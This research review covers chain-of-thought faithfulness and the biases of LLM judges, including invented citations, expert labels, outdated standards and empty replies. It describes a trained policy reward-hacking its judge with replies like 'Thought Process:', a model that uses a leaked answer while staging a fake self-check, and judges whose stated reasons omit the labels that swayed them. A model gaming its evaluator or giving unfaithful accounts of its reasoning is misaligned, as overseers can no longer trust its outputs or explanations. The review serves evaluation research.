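A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. To test this, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, inserted mistakes, or replaced the text with filler. If the answer stays the same after all these changes, the model probably did not depend on the steps. How much models depended on the steps varied widely between tasks and had little relation to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a cruder version of the filler test, which replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. It also argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint that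 influenced the answer.

These tests can mislead in both directions. A model may notice a planted mistake and answer correctly without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in solutions to grade-school word problems. DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes still answered correctly in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error in the text, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder competition problems. An answer can also change because the edit disturbed the model more generally. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore swaps a step's content inside the model and counts the step as used only if the answer changes to the value the new content predicts. By this standard, the usual text edits overstate faithfulness.

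Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score each step separately. They slightly alter the numbers in the step, in the steps before it, or in both, and record the probability p that the model still gives its original answer:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|p_{11}-p_{10}| + |p_{01}-p_{00}|\,\right)$$

The first index is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and the second index does the same for the step itself. Suppose a recheck makes little difference when the earlier steps are intact (0.95 with the recheck intact, 0.94 with it altered) but helps a lot when they are altered (0.60 against 0.10). It scores 0.255, although altering only the recheck would have shown almost no effect. If the recheck has no effect in either case, the score is zero, and Zhao and colleagues call the step decorative.

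On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some of these steps were self-checks. An early step, right or wrong, can score near zero because the model can't answer yet. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average. But deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, so many of those steps were unnecessary.

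### Invalid examples and irrelevant traces

Doubts about whether steps need to be valid date from when people got models to reason by showing them worked examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the examples so that the reasoning made no sense. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one takes the 10 more chocolates that the sister had, adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

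An early OpenAI model solved 15.4% of 800 word problems when the examples in its prompt showed no steps. It solved 48.5% when the examples showed valid steps, 39.5% when the steps were invalid, and 11.0% when the steps used numbers and wording unrelated to the question. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on 23 harder tasks with another model, Codex, and accuracy with invalid examples again came close to accuracy with valid ones. The paper also reports errors in examples that other researchers had published as valid. One example replaced −41 with −61 for no reason, multiplied by −3, and still arrived at 123, which is the product of −3 and the original −41.

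When the model in the 2022 experiment answered correctly, its own steps were nearly always valid, even though the steps in the examples were not. It seems that the model could already write valid steps and learned from the examples to make them relevant and put them in order.

Training a model on bad steps is a stronger test, because the model then learns to write them itself. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the training data showed a standard search algorithm's record of every cell it considered. A program can check such a record line by line, which it can't do with ordinary prose. For some models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record for a different maze.

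| Text before the path in training | Correct paths | Valid records among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Record for the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Record for a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing a record helped the model a lot, and it did not matter whether the record had anything to do with the maze. As Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled a larger share of the records, accuracy dropped at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. This suggests that the model benefits more from consistent text than from meaningful text. They do not establish how the model uses the text.

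Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the records more valid either. In a model trained correctly on cave-like maps, it raised accuracy on such maps from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. These are tiny models that solve one kind of puzzle, although fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters gave largely similar results. The results show that intermediate text can be useful without being valid, but not that this is common in the reasoning of large models.

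### When the answer settles

If a model already has its answer before it starts writing, the written steps cannot be how it reached that answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers used a probe to read the model's likely answer from its activations, and also forced the model to answer. They then asked another model whether an answer had emerged, showing it only the text written so far.

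On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers revealed the final choice well before the text did. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% confidence throughout. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but its internal confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and its internal preference for an answer developed together. The contrast between the two tests was weaker in GPT-OSS. Smaller models also needed more of their reasoning on MMLU than the full-size DeepSeek-R1 did, so steps that are only for show in one model can be necessary in another.

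Even when a model needs to reason, it may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) kept only cases in which the model failed without reasoning, and cut the reasoning off after each sentence to measure the model's confidence in its final answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The models then often hedged and rechecked without changing the answer.

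On hard competition problems, gpt-oss-20b's answer stayed the same in only 27% of runs when half the numbers up to the jump were altered, compared with 72% when half the numbers after it were altered. Altering the later numbers therefore still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model must be using those steps, and Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling them epiphenomenal, meaning that they have little or no effect.

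A model that gives an answer early may simply know it, or may have got it from somewhere it shouldn't have. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems in which the problem's number was secretly the solution. On a problem about how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, the model could already give the leaked answer when the experimenters cut its reasoning short. When they let it finish, it first reached a different result, then appeared to correct itself and gave the leaked answer, so someone reading only the text would have seen a successful self-check.

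### What a recheck changes

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every point where eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, reached a candidate answer on five sets of maths problems. In more than 90% of cases, the reflection between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged. The share of reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%. Everything after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

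Rechecks of intermediate results find errors somewhat more often. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to separate rechecks from changes of strategy. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflective steps, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. All four models reflected most on MATH-500, although two of the other problem sets were harder. A large amount of checking is therefore weak evidence that a model found a problem difficult or took special care with it.

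Checking can be useful even if it rarely corrects an answer, because a model that is usually right has few errors to find. The share of wrong answers that checking corrects is a fairer measure. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% when it continued. On balance, continuing corrected about a fifth of the wrong first answers (3.8 of 19.1 percentage points).

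Suppose for simplicity that checking never spoils a right answer. Of 100 first answers, 81 are right and all of those pass the model's own recheck, but so do about 15 of the 19 wrong ones. An answer that passes is therefore right about 84% of the time, compared with 81% before the check. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so a model's statement that it checked its answer is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

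Reflection seems to help more in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that continued to the sixth candidate answer, and compared them with models trained on solutions that stopped at the first. The longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the first answers improved. The models did not get much better at correcting themselves, and training on more examples of successful corrections did not change that.

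### When checking catches errors

Some self-checks work. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the original steps were right 64% of the time and the corrected ones 84%. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found only a modest association between self-correction and accuracy overall, but once a model had made a detectable error, it was 39 percentage points more likely to recover if its reasoning included self-correction. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 initially favoured an answer that fits Python 2, then identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed both its text and the answer it favoured internally.

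Such turning points carry some information about the model's state. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared at a rate of 0.045 per step when the model was uncertain at some stage, and 0.020 when it was confident throughout. Because the second rate is almost half the first, these figures from Boppana and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that such moments occur almost exclusively alongside large shifts in belief.

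Switching approaches partway through a problem can also be a sign that a model's answer is wrong. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million pieces of reasoning and found that the model switched approaches in about 6% of them. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14% of solutions with a switch and 33% of those without. Part of the gap arises because models switch on problems they are already failing, but accuracy was still about 8 points lower with a switch after controlling for the problem.

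When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made the same small model reconsider every time, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Reconsidering corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong. A second attempt can therefore help even when the model's spontaneous changes in reasoning are a bad sign.

Further reasoning helps less when the problem doesn't contain the information needed to solve it. In *RiskCueBench* (2026), models watched the early part of a video and predicted what danger might follow. Self-correction was associated with a drop in accuracy of 15 to 26 percentage points, often because the model abandoned a correct first impression.

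### Confidence after longer reasoning

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Longer reasoning sometimes worsens calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how confident expert panels were in statements about climate and cancer hazards. Without reasoning, the model overstated the panels' confidence by 6% on climate and 15.6% on cancer. When allowed a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the overstatement grew to 21.3% and 35.6%. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned, and found that deeper reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. Calibration error rose by 7 percentage points in OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 in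 Claude.

Other experiments found the reverse. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration improves as a model reasons, although forcing it to continue for longer does not always improve calibration further. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which used tasks with several solutions, longer reasoning was associated with lower and more accurate confidence. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a model can discover how many solutions it had missed by searching for more, but it cannot find out what an expert panel decided by reasoning for longer.

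## How judges respond to citations, named standards and expert labels

An LLM judge often receives only a finished answer. That answer may cite a paper, name a standard, or carry a label attributing it to an expert. Researchers measure how much such a cue influences the judge by adding it to an otherwise unchanged answer and counting how many verdicts change.

### Adding an invented reference

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, used this approach to test whether both people and models overlook false information when judging, and whether gender, signs of authority and attractive presentation sway them. Nobody needs to know which answer is better, because the method measures only how a judge responds when the text changes. Both kinds of judge were vulnerable to varying degrees, and the researchers used these weaknesses to attack LLM judges.

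Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built the idea into a framework called CALM, which tests judges for 12 biases. For authority, they took 150 pairs of answers and had a language model invent a source for one answer in the pair. One of their illustrations backs the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 with page 143 of a nonexistent book. They report two rates:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i = \hat{y}_i\,] \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i = y_i^{\text{rerun}}\,]$$

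Here y is the judge's original verdict, ŷ is its verdict after the reference appears, and the rerun is a second verdict on the unchanged pair. The rerun is necessary because the judges ran with some randomness and sometimes gave a different verdict on the same pair.

| Judge | Same verdict after the reference | Same verdict on a rerun | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |
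| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |

The robustness rate alone overstates the reference's effect on GPT-4-Turbo, because about 15% of its verdicts changed with the reference and nearly as many changed without it. With only 150 pairs, that small difference and Claude's five-point difference could both be chance, but ChatGPT's is too large for that. References given as web links changed the fewest verdicts, while books and quotations changed more.

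The robustness rate counts changes in both directions, so a judge that spotted an invented reference and marked the answer down for it would look biased. The judge would have good reason to mark it down, because a writer who makes up a source may have made up other things. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which judges openly favoured an answer for its citations, but the rates in the table do not show how common that was.

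### Wrong answers with citations

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which a judge that follows the citation is always wrong. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions. A language model added invented citations and academic language to each wrong answer and made the right answer more casual. One question was what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer was that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one was that "Sokolov et al." had documented in 2021 that phones die. The judge had to pick the correct answer from the two, so guessing would score 50%.

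| Judge | Standard instructions | With a warning about citations | After critiquing its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges scored on the original answers, but another of their tests allows a rough comparison. That test also used TruthfulQA, with assertive wrong answers, hesitant right ones and no citations. The same three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%. The judges evidently knew most of the facts, so the citations probably caused most of the errors.

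Some rewrites also changed what an answer claimed. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The wrong answer was that Wakefield had documented a link between vaccination and autism in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. No such link exists, but Wakefield did claim one in the paper, so a judge could choose this answer as an accurate description of it. When Claude critiqued its own verdict, it called the research fraudulent but kept the verdict.

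Yin and colleagues warned judges that citations do not make an answer more correct and that a casual or unsure answer may be right. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, compared with 28 for self-critique. But every wrong answer in this test had citations and no right answer did, so a judge that always chose the answer without citations would score 100%. The warning may have made the judges examine the facts, or it may only have made them distrust citations. Distrust would reduce accuracy wherever citations are good evidence, an effect this test could not measure.

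### When references lower the score

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers to 50 questions from Chen and colleagues' set, one answer at a time, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the clean answers an average of 9.12, but only 3.94 when they contained an incorrect or irrelevant authoritative reference, a drop that authority bias would not predict. Answers with a factual error scored 4.00. The size of the drop is doubtful, because the researchers had kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.94.

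An AI judge may penalize an answer's tone more heavily than a factual error. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, and the score GPT-4o-mini gave fell by 13%. When they made the answers sarcastic instead, it fell by 96%.

The relevance of the citations may explain part of the difference between Gao and colleagues' result and the earlier ones. Yin and colleagues' citations appeared to support the exact claim the judge had to assess. An irrelevant reference gives a judge no reason to believe the answer, and the judge may count it as an error or as clutter. Gao and colleagues' scoring instructions stressed correctness and relevance, which would have encouraged judges to penalize such references.

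The effect of a citation may also depend on whether the judge compares two answers or scores one. A judge choosing between two similar answers may use a citation to break the tie, whereas a judge scoring a single answer can deduct points for a bad reference. Ye and colleagues found that biases generally had more effect on question sets where the two answers were probably closer in quality.

The choice of judge clearly matters. The differences in Ye and colleagues' results range from 1 to 24 points on the same task, and a related experiment suggests that a citation can even have opposite effects in different models. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and had seven models respond. When the claim was false, an invented citation made errors less common in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4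 mini, but more common in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. The journal's prestige made almost no difference to any model.

Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues attribute this to pressure from authority, but the citation supported the true claim, so deference to it should have reduced errors. Suspicion of the citation fits the result better. All these explanations remain tentative, because these models were answering rather than judging, and no experiment on judges has separated the effects of relevance, form of verdict and choice of model.

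### Expert labels

A label that names an expert gives the judge even less to check than a reference does, because there is nothing to look up. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected a correct and an incorrect program for each of 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages. They inserted a one-line comment at the top of the program and asked judges whether the program was correct. The next table shows how often each judge accepted incorrect Python programs.

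| Judge | No comment | "An expert wrote this" | "A beginner wrote this" | "Correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 39.2% | 29.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 18.7% | 13.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 16.5% | 15.1% | 41.9% |

The expert comment had a small effect, and the direction varied. It made GPT-4o and Gemini slightly more lenient in most of the tests, but not Claude or Llama. The beginner comment had a more consistent effect, making judges stricter in 95% of cases. They also rejected more correct programs, so they were not more discerning. In JavaScript, the share of correct programs that Claude accepted fell from 67.2% to 48.4%.

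A comment saying only "correct code" had far more influence than the claim of expertise. With that comment, Llama accepted 83.3% of the correct Python programs instead of 49.0%, but its acceptance rate for incorrect ones rose by a larger proportion, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from 3.0 to 2.0. Having the judge write test cases before deciding did not remove the effect in Gemini, the only model on which Moon and colleagues tried it.

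Expert labels had a clearer effect when the judge had to compare two answers. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, showed six judges 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a sentence about where each text came from, then swapped the labels and asked again. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 18 percentage points more often when it had the expert label and the second was of unknown origin than when the labels were swapped. For "human" against "unknown", the difference was 7 points. Other labels had more influence. Qwen3-235B preferred stories by an "educated" author, with a difference of 74 points.

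These figures may understate how many verdicts changed. Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but their tables show the net change in how often the judge picks the first text, so flips in opposite directions would cancel out. The 18-point result for experts comes from one judge on one kind of task.

A judge with tools can check the work itself but may still defer to an expert's opinion over its own findings. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had moved 200 rows of data between databases, and the judge confirmed that all of them had arrived. It scored the run 0.99 in the ordinary condition. When it also received an incorrect negative assessment from an "expert", it deferred to that assessment, scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

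### What judges say about the cues

Marioriyad and colleagues also recorded how often a judge's written reasons mentioned the label. GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label. None of the six judges mentioned the "human" or "LLM" label more than 2% of the time. The 2025 paper *The Silent Judge* had also found that judges' justifications never mentioned the labels that shifted their verdicts.

A low rate of mentioning the label doesn't by itself prove concealment, because the judges had room only for a brief reason and a candid judge would have to mention a label only when it affected the decision. But GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the expert label often enough that some mention would be expected, and its stated reasons showed no sign of the label's influence.

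How often a judge mentions a label doesn't reliably show how much the label affected its choices. When judging explanations, Gemma 3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 46%, although ethnicity labels barely changed their choices. On the same task, Qwen3 mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons and did favour educated authors. When it judged stories, it mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons, even though education labels had a very large effect on its choices.

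This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues, who describe authority bias as one that judges state openly. The difference may come from where the cue appears. A judge can praise a citation inside an answer as one of the answer's merits, which looks like ordinary grading, but a label attached from outside is harder to defend as a reason.

### When a real source does not support the claim

Many citation checks establish only whether a source exists or concerns the right topic, not whether it supports the claim. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared an automatic citation checker with human reviewers and found that they agreed on only 46% of the citations in a sample. The checker could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases, and it could not assess whether a real work supported the claim.

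A large share of a model's citations can point to real papers that do not fully support its claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined models' answers to open biomedical questions, using two LLM judges to compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. DeepSeek-V4 gave 3,342 citations to papers that exist, all of which would pass a check for existence. One judge rated 41.2% as fully supporting the claim, 45.8% as partly supporting it and 13.1% as not supporting it at all. The other judge rated 7.6% as not supporting it. The true figures are uncertain because some support may be in parts of the papers that neither judge read.

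Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models notice when a legal citation no longer supports its claim. Verma replaced the case in some citations with another real one and changed only the page number in others. When models missed a wrong page, they had accepted the citation because the case was on the right subject. Telling them to verify the cited page helped them catch more errors but also made them reject more sound citations. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, cite a similar finding by Qian and colleagues, whose citation judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not warrant.

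Judges can do better when they are asked specifically whether a source supports a claim, and when they assess one claim at a time. *GANDR* (2026) splits legal answers into single assertions and checks each against its source. Measured against the judgments of two annotators with legal training, the checker caught 87.5% of the assertions that needed attention, and 80.2% of those it flagged did need it. The sample of 148 was balanced across the checker's verdicts, so the rates in ordinary use could differ. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) has a judge decide whether a verbatim quotation from a clinical guideline supports a claim, and forbids it to use any other evidence, so the guideline's reputation gives the claim no extra credit.

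### Named standards and guidelines

Nearly all of this evidence concerns references and reputations. None of these experiments on judges shows how many verdicts change when a claim to follow a particular clinical guideline or ISO standard is added to an otherwise unchanged answer. Gao and colleagues warn that a judge might reward invented references to telecommunications standards, but they report only one combined result for all authoritative references. Few studies test named standards directly, and the results for citations may not carry over, because naming a standard can imply that somebody followed it, while citing a study doesn't imply anything about how the work was done. The tests with workplace chats described earlier used descriptions of methods rather than their names.

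The closest test is by Shah and colleagues, who studied whether judges notice that a standard is out of date. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet as numbered documents called RFCs, and newer ones often replace older ones. The researchers took 48 replacements and wrote answers that were wrong because they cited the old document for a date after its replacement. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no statement that one had replaced the other. In some conditions, it also saw a line from a record of which documents were still in force. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as current.

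| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Errors caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges could therefore often recognise an outdated standard, but a single line from an official-looking record made them accept it. When they had only the texts, they nearly always accepted the same citation for a date before the replacement, so they were not simply suspicious of old documents. They may have relied on similar titles, though. They sometimes flagged a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, and in every such case the two titles were almost identical.

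Trusting a record is sensible if it is complete, but this one listed no replacement for half of the outdated documents, just as it listed none for the current ones. A missing entry should therefore only have halved the odds that a document was outdated. A judge that was 95% sure from the texts that a document was outdated should still have been about 90% sure after seeing the record. Nobody had told the judges how much was missing, but they did no better when the line said only that no replacement was recorded, which was true.

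When the line was presented as an unverified note, or the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching. They also went back to flagging documents that had only been updated. Gemma again caught at most 5 of the 13 errors it had found from the texts alone.

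## How judges respond to arguments that look thorough

Even without citations or an expert label, an argument can look sound because it has all the parts of a sound one: a statement that it will work step by step, the expected stages and a conclusion. A judge that gives credit for the presence of these parts may miss that one of them is wrong or empty.

### Empty replies to maths problems

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from a training run that went wrong. The researchers were training a small policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge. The judge saw the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response's final answer matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses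 were just "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct. Policies trained against models that score each step can collapse in a similar way.

The researchers then tried ten empty replies on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Some were reasoning openers such as "Solution", and others were a punctuation mark or a blank space. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The general-purpose judges had instructions to reject unclear or incomplete solutions.

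| Judge | Average false-positive rate, all replies and question sets | Blank space, MATH problems | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 92.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 70.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 29.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 44.5% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 8.5% | 15.2% |

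The promise to reason step by step worked better than a blank space on GPT-4o, o1 and the Qwen models. The blank space worked better on Claude and Llama. These judges sometimes accepted a reply with no content, so signs of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more than chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

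Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and marks the reply correct without checking it. When they left the question out of the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school word problems and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

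Acceptance rates on problems of different difficulty also give the explanation mixed support. Qwen2.5-72B accepted fewer empty replies (54%) on problems from AIME, a hard American math competition, as one would expect if it had to solve a problem before accepting a reply. But Claude 4 Sonnet accepted more on AIME (28%) than on the grade-school problems (5%), and Llama 3 70B accepted 89% on the AIME problems, few of which it could have solved.

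Having the judge reason before giving its verdict did not reliably reduce false positives. With a chain of thought and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Training worked much better. The researchers started with 160,000 graded responses that an earlier team had used to train a judge. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these sentences as wrong. They call the judges trained on the combined data Master Reward Models, or Master-RMs. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case.

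Most of that improvement came from the original data. The earlier team's judge, built on the same Qwen2.5-7B model, accepted only 1.1% on average, although its worst case was 11.5%. The added fragments eliminated most of the remaining acceptances, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On two public tests of judges, the Master-RM scored 94.5% and 84.4%, compared with 95.0% and 82.5% for the earlier judge.

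The repair is narrow, however. It teaches a judge not to mistake a solution's opening for an answer. The researchers leave later phrases, such as those that signal self-verification, to future work. The judge also compares only final answers, so it would accept a correct answer reached by invalid steps.

### Errors that cost too little

A judge that grades proofs has to assess the steps themselves. If it only looks for steps on the page, it can be too strict as easily as too lenient. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level proofs, cites an earlier finding that LLM judges accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance was therefore at most 1.33 (100/75), which makes acceptance very weak evidence that an output is correct. *QEDBENCH*'s own judges tended to be too lenient in discrete mathematics and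 too strict in continuous analysis, where they took marks off valid proofs for leaving out standard steps that experts take as understood.

Judges seem to overrate flawed arguments partly because they are well presented. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements in score and found that 80% of them combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental logical errors. A judge without a reference solution or marking scheme scored the weakest proofs 1.7 points too high on average.

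In other cases, the judge finds the error but deducts too few marks. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams, using a reference solution and a marking scheme with points for each step. They also had the models mark 224 solutions to the same problems written by other models. The table shows how often each judge was at least two points away from the expert's score.

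| Judge | Students' answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker re-marked 50 of the students' answers and was never two points away.

One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x* and then used the wrong function for the rest of the problem. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a major error but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. The judge had applied a common marking convention, under which a student loses marks for a mistake only once and still gets credit for later work that follows from it. The expert's scheme did not allow this, because the later parts depended on having the right function.

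Another student wrote that the sides of a triangle were all equal "by the Law of Cosines", without showing the algebra. Gemini gave full marks for this apparent compliance, reasoning that the phrase implied the student had done the algebra, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. Mao and colleagues chose these examples from the large disagreements, so they are not typical of Gemini's marking. Among the 64 students' answers on which Gemini was at least two points out, the most common cause, in 26 cases, was a difference over how severely to penalise an error.

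### Legal analyses with every step in place

A model can follow the standard order of argument in human rights law without applying it well. When someone complains that a state has violated their freedom of expression, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with it and, if so, whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases and asked it to write an assessment and predict the ruling. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated the assessments for 22 cases.

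GPT-5.4 nearly always included all four steps, even when its instructions did not mention them. Instructions from a legal expert raised the students' average rating for comprehensiveness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the number of correct predictions fell from 18 to 17 out of 22. A program that always predicted a violation would also have got 17 right. Across 60 rated assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08. If the ratings were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.33, but they covered only 22 cases, so the true uncertainty is larger. Most ratings were also 4 or 5, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

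Matching the court's ruling is a fair test of a forecast but a weaker test of an argument, because a good argument can lose in a close case and the court knows things that the model does not. For example, in a case about photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey, the court accepted that the interference was lawful partly because the parties did not dispute it, but GPT-5.4 had not seen the parties' submissions.

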